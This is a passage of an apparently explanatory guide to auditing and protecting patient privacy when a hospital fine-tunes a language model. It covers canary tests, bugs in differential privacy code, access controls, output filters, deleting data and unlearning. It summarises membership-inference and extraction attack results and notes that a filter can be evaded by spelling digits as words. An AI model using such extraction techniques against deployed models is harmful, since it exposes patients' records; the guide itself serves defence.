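Errors in differential privacy (DP) code are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source DP libraries. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers each time, and compares the program's internal values. This shows where the error is, which an attack on the finished model can't do. A hospital that runs its own DP training can use the tool on invented records before training on real ones.

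A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a better attack or a different canary might have succeeded. One-run tests can also miss leaks for other reasons. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the example of a program that publishes one randomly chosen record in full. That person has no privacy, but a tester who has to guess whether each of hundreds of canaries was in the file will be right only about half the time. Canaries can also obscure one another's effects, because they all change the same weights and the tester doesn't know which others are in the file. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes a way to design canaries that overlap less.

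LoRA makes the results harder to interpret. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that Panda and colleagues' method mostly gave a bound above 1 for full fine-tuning but didn't always do so for LoRA. A low figure for the hospital's adapter could mean that little leaked or that the test was too weak to detect the leak.

If a client has already trained a model without canaries, it can compare training notes with notes it left out. But the two groups may differ in other ways. If all the left-out notes are from a later year, for example, the test may detect the year. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes a method that corrects for such differences, but a random split made before training is easier to defend.

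### Responding to signs of trouble

The right response depends on what the tests found:

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| The model reveals only canaries with many notes | Remove duplicates and copied paragraphs, then retrain |
| The model reveals canaries with one or two notes | Retrain with fewer passes, then add DP if that isn't enough |
| The last checkpoint leaks but an earlier one doesn't | Use the earlier one and delete the later ones |
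| The membership test succeeds but extraction fails | Hide token probabilities and narrow access; add DP if membership itself is sensitive |
| Drafts contain real identifiers that aren't in the chart | Clean the training file again and retrain |
| The lower bound is above the promised ε | Stop the release and look for the error |

Gradient clipping without noise isn't a dependable substitute for differential privacy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing*, clipping cut extraction from Gemma-2-2B at ten copies from 88.1% to 40.8%. But for Gemma-3-1B at 50 copies, extraction was higher with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%). When noise was added at ε = 5, none of the 9,600 attack attempts across four models succeeded. The noise also lowered accuracy, much more for Llama-3.2-1B than for Gemma-2-2B.

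After retraining, the hospital should test with new canaries and new coin flips. If it keeps adjusting the settings until one set of canaries passes, the result is weak evidence about other records.

### Who may query the model

Access controls can make an attack slower and easier to notice. The hospital should first give access to a small group of named clinicians who sign in individually, and log who sent each query. If some notes are especially sensitive, such as those from an HIV clinic, the hospital can train a separate adapter on them for that clinic's staff.

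A company that serves several hospitals should likewise train one adapter per customer. Each adapter takes up only 34 megabytes, and they can all share one copy of the base model. The server must choose the adapter based on the user's login, because a user who could type in an adapter's name could query another hospital's adapter. Caches and logs should also be separated by customer.

Hiding token probabilities blocks the simplest membership tests, but Panda and colleagues cite two methods for recovering probabilities that a service doesn't display.

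A classifier's confidence scores can also reveal which records it was trained on. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) used such scores to attack a model they had tuned to detect users in distress. By concentrating on conversations that were hard for a separate classifier to classify, they identified 19% of the distressed conversations in the training data at a 5% false positive rate, 3.5 times as many as the standard attack found. Filtering by content didn't protect these conversations, but adding noise to the scores helped. An insurer whose model sorts claims could return only the category, without a confidence score.

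Rate limits are effective against attacks that need many queries. With a limit of 200 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need 500 days to collect 100,000 responses. But someone who knows a patient's name and the note template may need only one query to get a phone number, and no practical rate limit prevents that.

An output filter can catch some of these cases. The hospital's filter could block any name, phone number or record number in a draft that isn't in the chart the clinician entered. It wouldn't catch a diagnosis or an unusual family story, and a user might get around it by asking for the digits as words. If the filter instead compares drafts with the training file, it needs its own copy of the private data, and blocking a draft can confirm that the text was in the file.

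None of these controls works for a keyboard model that runs on users' phones, so all its protection has to come from the training data and training method.

### Deleting the files and copies

When the model has passed its tests, the hospital should work through every place where the job left data:

- **Training and test files.** Delete the exported files on the hospital's own machines as well as the provider's copies. Some storage services keep earlier versions of a deleted file, so check for those too.
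- **Checkpoints.** Delete all except the one in use, including any that store extra data for resuming training.
- **Logs.** Include batch jobs, error reports and the testers' own results, which may contain the patient details that they managed to extract.
- **Backups.** Providers often can't remove one file from a backup, so ask when the backup expires. If anyone restores it earlier, they must repeat the deletions.
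- **The adapter.** Delete it when the hospital retires the model, along with copies in other regions and any full model into which somebody has merged it.

If the hospital holds the encryption key, destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. The training file and the adapter need separate keys, or the hospital would lose the tuned model as well. After the deletion, the hospital should try to open each deleted item by its old identifier and ask the provider to confirm the deletion in writing.

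The hospital should keep the training settings, a summary of the test results and a list of the records it used, in case regulators ask for them. It should also keep the canary list for as long as any copy of the model might exist, because a model that has memorised the planted canaries but not the held-back ones probably came from the hospital's training run.

### Removing a patient from the weights

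Deleting a note doesn't undo the changes that training on it made to the weights. Training added many small updates together, and each one depended on weights that earlier notes had already changed, so nobody can simply subtract one patient's share at the end.

With LoRA, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, because training never changed the base weights. The hospital can then train a new adapter without the patient's notes. Retraining this way is the most reliable form of unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. At the prices estimated earlier, retraining an 8-billion-parameter model in-house would cost about $18 in computing without DP. In January 2027, clients of OpenAI's closing service will lose the option to retrain. After that, a client that has to remove one person's data may have to give up the whole tuned model.

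Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method for larger jobs, called SISA, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The client splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. If the hospital put 1,000 patients in each of eight parts, it would have to retrain only one model to remove a patient. But each model would learn from only an eighth of the data, and eight drafts of a note are harder to combine than votes on a category.

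Other methods adjust the finished model. The simplest reverses the usual training step on the unwanted notes, which makes the model less likely to produce their words. *MUSE*, a 2024 benchmark, tested eight such methods on 7-billion-parameter models. Most stopped the models from reproducing the text to some degree, but only one avoided severe leaks in membership tests, and the methods often damaged the model's general abilities. If a method makes a deleted note much less likely than notes that were never in the training file, that difference also shows that the note was once there.

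The removed text may also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but compressing the weights to four bits, a routine way to save memory, raised that to 83%. Before relying on a provider's unlearning service, the hospital could ask the provider to remove half of the planted canaries, then test whether the model responds to them as it does to the ones the hospital held back, both before and after compression.

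DP training with a small patient-level ε leaves less to remove, because the model would have been almost the same without any one patient. But each retraining adds to the total ε, so the hospital should group deletion requests where the law allows.
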